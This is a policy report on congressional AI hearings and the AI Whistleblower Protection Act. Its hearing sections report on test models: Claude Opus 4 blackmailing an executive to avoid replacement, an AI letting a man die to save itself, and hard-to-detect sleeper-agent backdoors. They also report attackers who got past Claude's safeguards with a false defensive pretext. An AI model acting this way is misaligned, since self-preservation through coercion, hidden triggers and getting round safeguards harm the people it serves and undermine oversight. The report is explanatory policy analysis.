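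Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee the following day. In May 2023 he had told senators that some AI models should need a licence. This time he said requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, asked the four executives present whether they needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to help develop standards. Three said yes. Altman answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

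Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential. The chair, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, was pleased that all four witnesses opposed what he later called a "heavy-handed regulatory approach" (Fox Business, *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*). The witnesses' agreement is not very informative, because all four led companies that sell AI or the chips and computing power behind it.

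Altman hadn't changed his mind about how soon AGI would come. In her written testimony, Toner quotes him as saying that developers would probably build it during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. One can still reasonably oppose licensing, for example because there is no agreed way to assess a model's risks. But Altman's new position also suited OpenAI's commercial interests and the party now in power. Hawley had this kind of testimony in mind when he said in 2024 that executives have a financial interest in what they tell Congress.

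### Jack Clark and the blackmail test

Members had a much longer discussion about losing control of AI at a hearing on competition with China. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had led policy at OpenAI, told the select committee that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient. "We have to get safety right," he said, according to the official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025). He expected that companies could build "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, by late 2026 or early 2027.

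Clark described an Anthropic experiment in which researchers asked Claude Opus 4, then the company's most advanced model, to act as an assistant at a fictional firm and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the firm would soon replace the model and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair to preserve itself. Clark said models from every major lab behaved similarly in tests, but that the situation was extreme and nobody had yet seen such behavior in the real world.

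Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, told Clark that he found the experiment disturbing and asked if he should be worried. Clark said no, because AI companies do this research and publish it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said Anthropic's research had shown that such "sleeper agents" were possible and very hard to detect, and that checking a single model would take one of the company's teams about a month. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

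He had reason not to, because publishing a dangerous result lets others study it but does not fix the model, and no federal law required the companies to keep publishing. Clark seemed to recognise this, since he suggested that Congress consider how to preserve the practice. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was among the developers that disclosed serious containment failures. That supports what Clark said about the company's openness but makes his reassurance to Dunn look too confident.

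In his opening statement, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, had played a clip from *The Matrix*, a film about machines that have escaped human control. He asked Clark about a second experiment, in which an AI called Alex saved itself by letting a man called Kyle die. Clark began to explain that researchers test models in extreme circumstances. Krishnamoorthi cut in to ask whether the answer was yes, and Clark said, "Correct."

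Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked how the United States could benefit from AI that does its own research, and where the "red line" was. Clark said nobody would want an AI system to design its own successor if it occasionally tries to blackmail people. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who runs government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, answered more directly. He put the red line at AI that can build its successors and control its own future. Beall, who wasn't speaking as an insider at a frontier lab, gave the starkest warnings of the day. He told the committee that humanity was also in a second race, against time, to avoid losing control of superintelligence.

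Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country's loss of control could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time had run out, so she requested written answers.

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked Clark whether some high-risk uses of AI should require outside verification, even if only to check that a company was following its own standards. Clark said it was "too early" because government and industry first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. By his own forecast, powerful AI could arrive about six months after that, which would leave Congress little time to make the tests compulsory.

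Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues, then asked whether safety would slow the country down. Clark thought safety would help companies sell more AI, as seat belts and airbags had helped sell cars, though his comparison omitted the laws that eventually required carmakers to fit them. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, was the only member to ask about conflicts of interest at Anthropic, mentioning staff who had worked for the Biden administration. Clark said the company's goal was simply to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on".

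Fourteen members asked questions. Four of them, Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Moran and Tokuda, two from each party, asked about AI that turns on people or escapes their control. Members engaged with the subject more than they had at the September 2024 hearing. The commentary *Congress Asks Better Questions* called the June session "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". That may be too strong, since senators had discussed extinction with leading AI scientists in July 2023, but members of both parties were now asking about specific experiments.

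### Anthropic's witnesses in December

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations worldwide. The hackers tricked the model by presenting the attack as defensive work for legitimate companies (IAPP, *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*). Three Republican chairmen on the House Homeland Security Committee cited the report when they invited Anthropic, Google and Quantum Xchange to testify (House Homeland Security Committee, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025). They wanted to hear from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*, 2025), but the company sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous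 abilities.

Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican and one of the three, told the hearing, "If we don't get this right, we're screwed." Graham asked for fast, secure channels through which companies could warn the government and each other about new threats. Ogles suggested a working group in response, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, later sent all four witnesses written questions, which are printed in the hearing record, the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025).

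Better channels would probably help, but the attack also showed that hackers could get around Anthropic's safeguards with a false story. An outside expert might have emphasized that more than the company's own witness, who had less reason to.

Two weeks earlier, Chhabra (2025) had told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to advanced chips was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. He said the Biden administration had not acted quickly or decisively enough. Clark had asked for tighter export controls in June, and Toner had defended the existing ones in May. Toner's support matters more because Chhabra and Clark work for Anthropic, and the controls also hold back its Chinese competitors.

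### Did any whistleblower testify about catastrophic risk?

The three whistleblowers in the table all came from Meta, and none testified about building or testing its most advanced AI models. Wynn-Williams came closest when she talked about military uses of Llama, which she knew about from the press. Congress publishes no list of insiders who testify, so a less prominent whistleblower may have spoken in private or at a hearing that attracted little notice.

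Clark and Graham testified about dangerous AI on Anthropic's behalf, but the company had already published what they described. Toner warned about superintelligence without accusing any company. A company deserves some credit for publishing results that embarrass it, but it still decides what to publish. Unlike Saunders, who had described OpenAI's security, nobody in the table told Congress about something a frontier lab had kept quiet.

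Fear may be part of the explanation. Wynn-Williams told Durbin that former colleagues had contacted her to say they remembered the meetings she described. Anyone at a frontier lab who was considering testifying could see what she risked by speaking publicly. Committees may also not have looked for a witness from a frontier lab, since a hearing on trade secrets or Chinese hackers does not need one.

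### China, child safety and loss of control

China was the main reason Congress wanted to hear from insiders in 2025. It was all or much of the subject of every hearing in the table except the one with Sattizahn and Savage, who talked about children. Members asked Wynn-Williams about both topics. A week after the two researchers testified, Hawley held another hearing on chatbots that harm children, including OpenAI's ChatGPT. He heard from parents, AI safety experts and psychologists, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *ICYMI* (2025).

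None of these hearings was called to examine loss of control, so in that sense China and child safety did displace it. But senators had asked little about it in 2024 either, and House members asked more in June 2025. The China hearing gave Republicans and Democrats a reason to discuss loss of control without criticising American companies. Clark used that reason when he told Moran that the United States would lose the race if it neglected the safety of AI that does research.

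The insiders' complaint that companies cannot police themselves lost more support. Senators had taken it up in 2024, but in a June 2025 discussion of norms for AI, Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat who supported federal rules, told Clark and the other witnesses, "You are all doing that on your own," and said that "the concern is China."

At a later hearing, Toner told Hawley that, as things stood, the winner of a race between the United States and China would be "the AI", CSET reported. She still wanted American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, but saw no benefit to the United States if AI overran the planet as a result.

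## What would the AI Whistleblower Protection Act do?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would forbid employers from punishing workers who report certain AI dangers, security lapses or violations of law to the government, to Congress or to their own managers. It would not set safety standards for AI. The Office of Senator Chris Coons said in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) that severance and confidentiality agreements were discouraging AI workers from taking concerns to the federal government. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is ten pages long, and much of its effect depends on how it defines a few terms.

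### What workers could report

An "AI security vulnerability" is any failure or lapse in security that could let someone acquire "emerging artificial intelligence technology" by theft or other means. Emerging technology means a system about as capable as the best of its time, or more so. The worker would not have to show that anyone had stolen the technology or explain what a thief might do with it. Saunders's claim that hundreds of engineers could have copied GPT-4 fits this definition well. The definition would not cover a lapse that exposed only an outdated model, even if that model could still do harm.

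An "AI violation" can be a breach of any federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. It can also be a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security, even if that failure breaks no law.

The Act would apply far beyond frontier labs. It defines AI broadly enough to cover most machine learning, except for common products such as word processors with some AI embedded in them. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays the worker, so it would protect a nurse who reported a dangerous diagnostic system at her hospital. Read literally, the words "committed during" might even cover an AI company's failure to pay overtime to the people training its model. The drafters left that question open, and courts might well reject such a broad reading.

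### Who could report, and to whom

The Act would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. They could report to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor, or a colleague who they reasonably believe has the authority to investigate or stop the problem. The Act would give the same protection to people who testify in or assist with an official investigation.

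The Act does not protect disclosures to journalists, the general public or outside safety researchers. An OpenAI employee would therefore be protected for giving a Senate committee the testimony that Saunders gave in 2024, but not for publishing it in a newspaper. The signatories of the June 2024 open letter had asked companies to tolerate public disclosure when other routes failed, but the Act does not protect it even then.

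A worker would need to "reasonably believe" that what she reports is a vulnerability or a violation. This is stricter than good faith, which is how Luskin describes the requirement in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. Good faith requires only honesty, while a reasonable belief also has to make sense given what the worker knew. An engineer would keep her protection if she misread a test result in a way a competent colleague might have, but not if she was sincerely convinced of a danger and had no evidence for it.

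The bill would bar employers from firing, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting or harassing a worker for a protected report, or discriminating against them "in any other manner". The ban would cover the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment, which matters because OpenAI used exit agreements to threaten departing employees.

### Dangers that break no law

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects federal employees who report wrongdoing. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, trace it to section 2302(b)(8) of title 5 of the US Code and note that courts have interpreted it for three decades. They write that courts have not required a looming catastrophe before an employee may speak up. The older law covers dangers to public health or safety,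 and the AI bill adds national security.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, think that under this standard the Act probably would not protect someone who reports fears of "highly speculative future harms". A researcher would therefore have a weak claim if they reported only a general belief that AGI will end badly, but a strong one if they had test results showing that a particular model can help a novice make a pathogen.

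Bullock and Arnold give an example that falls between these. A company's own tests show that its new model, with a little jailbreaking, can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards that its staff think users can easily get around, and it misdescribes the test results in public. An employee confidentially reports the real results to a government agency, and the company fires her. Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain whether the company did anything illegal. They doubt that the employee could do anything about losing her job under current law, but the Act would let her challenge the firing.

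They also explain why it makes sense to protect such reports before the conduct is illegal. When the music-sharing service Napster started in 1999, nobody was sure whether it was legal. By the time courts ruled, new sites were using slightly different technology, and judges at first found some of them lawful. AI companies could similarly create risks faster than legislators can prohibit them. Congress has already accepted this reasoning for some private-sector workers, including railroad workers who report hazardous conditions.

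The Act would protect reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, rather than reports of the danger itself. Gitau and colleagues found no precedent for this wording in federal whistleblower law and want Congress to delete it. They argue that a worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that the company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however cosmetic.

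They overstate the burden somewhat, because the worker would need only a reasonable belief on both points. The phrase also has a sensible purpose, since a lab that finds a dangerous ability in its model and deals with it properly has done what the public would want. But if an engineer tells her manager about a danger on the day she discovers it, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so it has not failed to. Taken literally, the Act might leave that first warning unprotected, even though it is the one a responsible company would most want to hear. Deleting the phrase would barely restrict companies, which could still handle the danger however they thought best, as long as they did not punish the person who reported it.

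### From the Labor Department to a jury

Congress has usually protected private-sector whistleblowers one industry at a time. Luskin lists nuclear power in 1978, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. Much of the AI bill's procedure comes from the airline law.

A worker would first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor, whose department would notify the employer. She would have to show that her report was probably a "contributing factor" in what the employer did to her, though not necessarily the main reason. The employer could still win, but only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, and the worker had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in a federal district court, where either side could ask for a jury. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass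 the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the option to sue would spare workers the long delays that are common in administrative cases.

The deadlines are confusing. A worker may not sue more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after she knew, or should have known, the important facts. Gitau and colleagues assume that the later date applies. They are probably right, because the Act also sets an absolute limit of ten years, which would be pointless if the earlier date applied. But these limits cover only lawsuits, and the worker must first complain to the Labor Department. The airline law allows 90 days for that complaint, and the Act appears to adopt the same limit along with the rest of the procedure, so a worker who waits longer could lose her case.

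A worker who won her case would get her job back with the seniority she would have had, and twice her lost pay with interest. She would also receive compensation for other losses, including the cost of lawyers and expert witnesses. The department or the court could order any other appropriate remedy.

Workers could not waive these rights through any contract, company policy or condition of employment, and an employer could not force a worker into arbitration or mediation before she sought relief. Arbitration, which many employment contracts require in place of a lawsuit, keeps disputes out of public view. The Act would also prevent a company from using a confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement against someone who made a protected report. It would not cancel the agreement for other purposes, so the company could still try to enforce it against someone who talked to a reporter.

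### An engineer who reports weak security

Suppose an engineer at a frontier lab discovers that several hundred colleagues could copy the weights of the company's newest model, though nobody has stolen it. Her manager says that fixing the problem would slow down research. She describes the problem to a Senate committee without copying the weights or handing over any code, and a month later the company fires her.

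Under existing federal law, her chances would depend largely on who owns the company and who its customers are. If it sells shares to the public, she could try the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report fraud against shareholders, but she would have to argue that the company had misled investors about its security. If it does work for the government, she could try a separate law for employees of federal contractors, but she would have to show that weak security was the kind of wrongdoing that law covers. Gitau and colleagues also mention a criminal statute against punishing people who give law enforcement officers truthful information about a federal offence, but it would not help her, because she went to Congress rather than to law enforcement, and poor security may not be an offence.

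She might also have a claim that does not depend on any whistleblower statute. In *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, Gantt suggests that someone fired for disclosing a serious risk could sue for wrongful termination in violation of public policy. But Gantt adds that employees need the law to assure them in advance that the company will not fire them, and an untested lawsuit cannot provide that assurance.

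California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed in September 2025, gives the engineer two possible routes. One is to report a danger, but the law protects employees who do this only if they are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests this could include anyone who works on information security, because unauthorised access to a model's weights can be such an incident if it causes harm. A narrower reading would cover only the safety team. If the engineer's job is to train models and she found the problem by chance, she may not qualify.

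She would also need reasonable cause to believe that the danger came from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a person would not count, however large it was. That is a serious gap for this engineer, because a thief may well intend to direct the stolen model personally.

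Even if she met these conditions, SB 53 might not have covered her report because of who received it. The law protects reports of danger to California's attorney general, a "federal authority", or certain people inside the company. The legislature did not define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress.

She could also report a violation of SB 53 itself. The law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights, so the company would have violated SB 53 if it had broken its published security promises. California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a violation of law to a government agency, or to a public body holding an investigation or hearing. This is probably her best argument in California, but the company could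 say that the committee was neither a government agency nor such a public body, or that its framework was too vague to commit it to anything specific.

She would have a much easier case under the Act. Poor protection for a leading model's weights counts as a "security vulnerability", and a congressional committee is one of the recipients the Act lists. Her job title would not matter, nor would the number of people a thief might hurt. The company would probably have to argue that it fired her for another reason, and the short time between her report and her dismissal would count against it.

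| | Existing federal law | California's SB 53 | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Depends on the employer and the statute | For dangers, employees responsible for critical safety risks; for violations of law, any employee | Any current or former employee or contractor |
| What they may report | Mostly particular kinds of wrongdoing | A catastrophic risk or a violation of law | A security lapse, a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
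| Does a report to a Senate committee count? | Depends on the statute | Unclear | Yes |
| The engineer's chances | Poor, unless she can show fraud or another covered wrong | Uncertain | Good |

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower provisions, one of several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics wanted. The law also applies only to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two such companies, OpenAI and xAI, though more have probably crossed the threshold since.

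The federal bill is weaker than California's law on internal reporting. California requires frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights, and requires the larger developers to give those employees an anonymous way to report concerns. The company must give the employee monthly updates and share the reports with its directors every quarter, unless the report accuses a director. This is close to the anonymous process that the open letter's signatories requested, and the Act contains nothing similar.

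The Act also covers violations of federal law but not state law, so it would not protect someone who reported a breach of SB 53 unless the breach also involved a security lapse or a substantial danger. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add state AI laws. Luskin proposes going further by protecting reports that a company has broken its own internal safety rules, which would have covered complaints about the rushed testing of GPT-4o. Companies might respond by writing weaker rules that are harder to break. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring companies to publish serious safety rules, as California does.

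### Agreements, outside testers and equity

In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues, who support the Act, described three gaps in it and in similar proposals. They advocate for whistleblowers, and one of them, Karl Koch, runs an organisation that helps AI workers raise concerns, so they would be expected to ask for more protection. Their criticisms are still specific enough to check against the text.

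Their first criticism is that the Act would help only people who had already spoken. A company could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against a protected whistleblower, but it could still ask every employee to sign one that appeared to forbid any report. Sayidali and colleagues cite a Government Accountability Office report from March 2026, which found that sweeping agreements deter people even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know that they are. In finance, the Securities and Exchange Commission addressed this problem with Rule 21F-17, which makes imposing such an agreement a violation in itself. One case under the rule in fiscal year 2024 ended in an $18 million penalty.

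Bullock and Arnold are more satisfied with the Act on this point. They think a clear federal statement that these contracts cannot override a whistleblower's rights would be an improvement, and it would certainly simplify lawyers' advice. But many employees never ask a lawyer, and a ban modelled on the SEC rule would help them too. Because the SEC rule is already in use, companies would have little basis for calling such a ban untested.

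The Act would also miss many of the people who test AI models. It covers only people paid by the employer, so it leaves out unpaid academics and volunteers who look for flaws. Paid evaluators work for a separate organisation, which often has a partnership with the lab instead of a paid contract. If they reported that a lab had hidden a bad result, the lab could cut off their access without firing anyone.

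Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They point out that Congress has had to close a similar gap before. In 2010 it extended Sarbanes-Oxley to employees of subsidiaries, in response to protests from Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy that the Labor Department was reading the law too narrowly. The department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the worker's employer was a subsidiary. Companies might invite fewer outsiders if they could not easily end their access, but a law could let them withdraw it for ordinary reasons and forbid them to do so as punishment.

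The remaining gap is that the Act would double a worker's lost "back pay" without specifying whether that includes shares. Gitau and colleagues think the Act would probably let a worker recover vested equity and might cover unvested equity, but they warn that courts often treat the value of such equity as speculative. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a court held that stock options were not wages.

The difference could be large. Self-reported figures cited by Gitau and colleagues put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If an engineer lost one year's pay, doubling only the cash would give her about $557,000, no more than she would have earned by keeping her job. Doubling the equity as well would give her more than $1.1 million. Employees of private companies also often depend on company-organised sales to cash in their shares, so an employer can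 hurt them without taking any shares away. Sayidali and colleagues say that one sentence expressly listing equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation would remove much of the doubt. It is strange that the drafters did not include such a sentence, since the threat to equity was what made OpenAI's agreements so effective.

Many AI workers are also in the United States on visas tied to their employer, as Gitau and colleagues point out. An engineer who loses her job may lose her right to stay in the country, and getting the job back two years later would be little help if she had already had to leave. Gitau and colleagues propose giving her temporary permission to stay and work while her complaint is pending.

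### Trade secrets and vague terms

An employee who warns about an AI system may need to reveal something the company has good reason to keep secret. Bullock and Arnold worry that too broad a law could let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to a competitor. They think the Act strikes a sensible balance because it protects only reports made to the government or inside the company. Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosure if other channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. They would exclude classified information, but acknowledge that such a rule would be unprecedented in the United States.

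A worker whose warning every official ignored would lose the Act's protection if she went public. Under the wider rule, an engineer who wrongly judged a danger to be imminent could publish instructions that made it worse. Letting her publish the warning but not the technical details might reduce that risk, though the two are sometimes hard to separate.

The Act also protects only a "lawful act" and does not specify how much material a worker may take. The engineer in the example could describe the weak security fairly safely. If she copied the weights to prove her point, she would probably lose her protection and commit a serious crime. Most cases would fall between these two, such as a worker who forwards an internal test report to a committee. California instructs its officials to consider trade secrets and security before they pass reports on, and exempts those reports from public records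 requests. The federal bill has no similar instructions for the members of Congress and agencies who would receive reports.

"Substantial and specific" is vague, and a company could reasonably complain that it would not know in advance which reports the Act protects. But the vague term seems better than SB 53's figures for a law that only forbids retaliation, because a company that is unsure whether a report qualifies can avoid liability by not punishing the person who made it. SB 53's figures are more precise but hard to apply. Nobody can say with confidence whether a flaw in a new model is likely to kill 49 people or 51, and LawAI fears that the threshold will discourage people from reporting. Gantt gives the example of an employee who discovers that a chatbot contributes to psychotic episodes. Her report would probably fall short of SB 53's threshold, but under the Act she could report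 a substantial and specific danger to public health.

### Rewards, penalties and an expert recipient

The Act would not pay whistleblowers for useful information. The SEC does, and Bullock and Arnold report that it has awarded more than $2.2 billion since its programme began in 2012. Luskin explains that Congress usually offers such awards only when it also sets standards for a whole industry. The money normally comes from the penalties companies pay for breaking those standards. A company that ignores a danger without breaking any law pays no penalty, so there would be no money for an award. Congress could pay awards from general funds, but it would then need someone to decide how much a warning was worth.

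The Act would not fine companies for retaliating either. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue per violation, and prison for people who knowingly retaliate. They argue that a $600,000 payout matters little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock for its staff. California's maximum of $10,000 per violation matters even less. A large fine would probably be a better deterrent, though prison terms could turn companies against a bill that few have opposed.

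The Act also does not create the expert government contact that Saunders had asked for. A worker could go to the "appropriate regulatory official", but Congress has not put any regulator in charge of catastrophic risk from AI. The Labor Department would decide whether a company had retaliated, but nobody would have a duty to investigate the danger itself. The European Union's AI Office already runs a reporting channel specifically for AI. An American version would need staff and money, and Congress could create one separately. Until it did, an engineer who reported poorly secured model weights might keep her job without anyone fixing the problem.

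### What the companies have said

The endorsers that Coons's office named when it announced the bill were whistleblower groups and organisations that campaign on AI policy, and none was a frontier lab. Bullock and Arnold wrote in June 2025 that there had been no substantial pushback from industry, and that some people who usually oppose AI regulation had welcomed similar protections in California, including Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the policy writer Dean Ball. The lack of opposition is easy to understand, since the Act would not delay a product or require any paperwork.

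The debate over SB 53 gives a better idea of where objections might come from. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it. These positions concerned the whole bill, most of which had nothing to do with whistleblowers. But legislators dropped whistleblower protections for contractors, among other provisions, to reduce the opposition, and the federal bill covers contractors.

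Drew reported in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI had updated its policy for handling complaints after Anthropic took similar steps. A good internal policy may solve a problem faster than any agency could. But a company can usually rewrite its policy, and an employee who thinks the company has broken it may not be able to take the company to court.

### Proving why someone lost a job

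A company that wants to fire a whistleblower can nearly always give another reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

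The Act would help a whistleblower by requiring her to show only that her report contributed to the decision to punish her. Gitau and colleagues would add a presumption, taken from another California law, that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. This would help when a company acts quickly, though a company could avoid the presumption by waiting more than 90 days. They also want courts to be able to protect a worker's job while her case continues. The airline procedure already lets the Labor Department order a worker's reinstatement once it finds reasonable cause to believe her, so the Act may be stronger on this point than they suggest.

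Much could still depend on the facts of a case, as a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reported that the company dismissed three safety researchers, who said it had punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers worried that other safety staff would now be afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

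*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that one of the three, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. METR is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI, so the Act would not protect a message sent only to METR. If the researchers had taken the same concerns to their managers or Congress, they could rely on those reports instead, and OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway.

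## Which of the insiders' claims led to legislation, and how far did it get?

As of early December 2026, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act is not law, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027. The same deadline applies to bills on the insiders' other claims, about outside testing, liability, stolen models and loss of control. Congress has passed a law against one kind of deepfake, but senators had introduced that bill before the September 2024 hearing.

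### The Act's sponsors and its committee

Grassley introduced the Act on 15 May 2025 with Senators Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar, Hawley and Schatz. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, joined later, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, bringing the sponsors to four Democrats and three Republicans. Blumenthal was still not a sponsor in May 2026. This is surprising, because he was the senator who invited the witnesses to talk about whistleblowers in 2024, and he agreed that existing law might not protect them. It doesn't show that he opposes the Act, since senators often vote for bills they never sponsored.

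Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both from California, introduced the House version, *H. R. 3460* (U.S. Congress, 2025), on the same day. BillTrack50 lists five more Democrats and one more Republican as sponsors. The Republican, John Moolenaar of Michigan, chaired the committee on China when Jack Clark told it about the blackmail experiment.

Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the Senate sent the Act to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which handles employment law. Scheduling a vote on the bill was therefore up to that committee's chair, Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, rather than Grassley. Twenty-two groups wrote to Cassidy later in 2025 in support of the Act, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They included the Center for Democracy & Technology,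 Public Knowledge and the National Employment Law Project.

The letter seems to have had little effect. Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows only one sponsor among the committee's 23 members, and by July 2026 the U.S. Senate bill had no recorded activity after its referral. The House version was referred to the Committee on Education and Workforce and has no recorded action since. There has been very little open opposition, so it is more likely that nobody who controlled either committee's agenda made the Act a priority.

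### The defence bill

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons tried to bypass the committee by filing an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act. Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment as "nearly identical" to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and consider it the bill's best chance of reaching a vote.

The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists the whistleblower amendment as number 6115, one of more than 200 that senators submitted for the defence bill in that day's record alone. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which here means only that a senator may call it up later. The House would also have to agree to it. MeriTalk reported that the House Armed Services Committee had already approved a different version of the bill by 44 votes to 12, and the two chambers have to negotiate a single text. The whistleblower provisions can become law through this bill only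 if that final text includes them.

Sayidali and colleagues say the defence version improves on the Act by covering contractors as well as employees. But the Act already covers independent contractors, as Gitau and colleagues note in an analysis that shares three authors with the Sayidali article. The amendment may cover more people, such as employees of a contracting firm, or the claimed improvement may be a mistake. Sayidali and colleagues also praise the amendment's remedies against retaliation, which the Act has too.

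A different whistleblower bill, which would protect and reward people who report breaches of export controls, has gone further. In May 2026 the Senate took up an amendment to it from Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, according to the Congressional Record. The bill's subject probably helped, because members of both parties had spent much of the previous year asking AI company witnesses about China, and export controls are one of the main ways to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies.

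### Two larger packages

Obernolte and Lieu included whistleblower protections in a second bill, the American Leadership in AI Act, in April 2026. The bill combines more than 20 proposals that already had support from both parties. The Office of Representative Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026) credits the report of a House task force on AI and doesn't mention the Senate hearing. Obernolte and Lieu led the task force in the previous Congress, and it consulted more than 100 experts.

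Lieu said the package was "not designed to be controversial", according to CNBC's *AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers*. He evidently considered whistleblower protection uncontroversial enough to include, but he left out the most contested questions, including whether companies should have to test AI used in critical infrastructure and whether federal law should override state law.

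Obernolte took on those harder questions in June, this time with Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who had written to Altman with Elizabeth Warren about OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024. They published their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft, to get comments before introducing it. One part deals with "Transparency, Independent Verification, and Whistleblower Protections" (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Sayidali and colleagues consider it a step forward "to an extent", but think the original Act is the strongest proposal.

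This draft combines whistleblower protection with a three-year ban on states regulating how companies develop AI models, though states could still regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the restriction on states a "generational mistake", though his organisation had endorsed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act a year earlier. If Trahan and Obernolte's approach passed, a worker in Montana would gain whistleblower protection that few states offer now. But the restriction on states led some of the Act's supporters to oppose the draft, even though it contained the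 Act's central idea.

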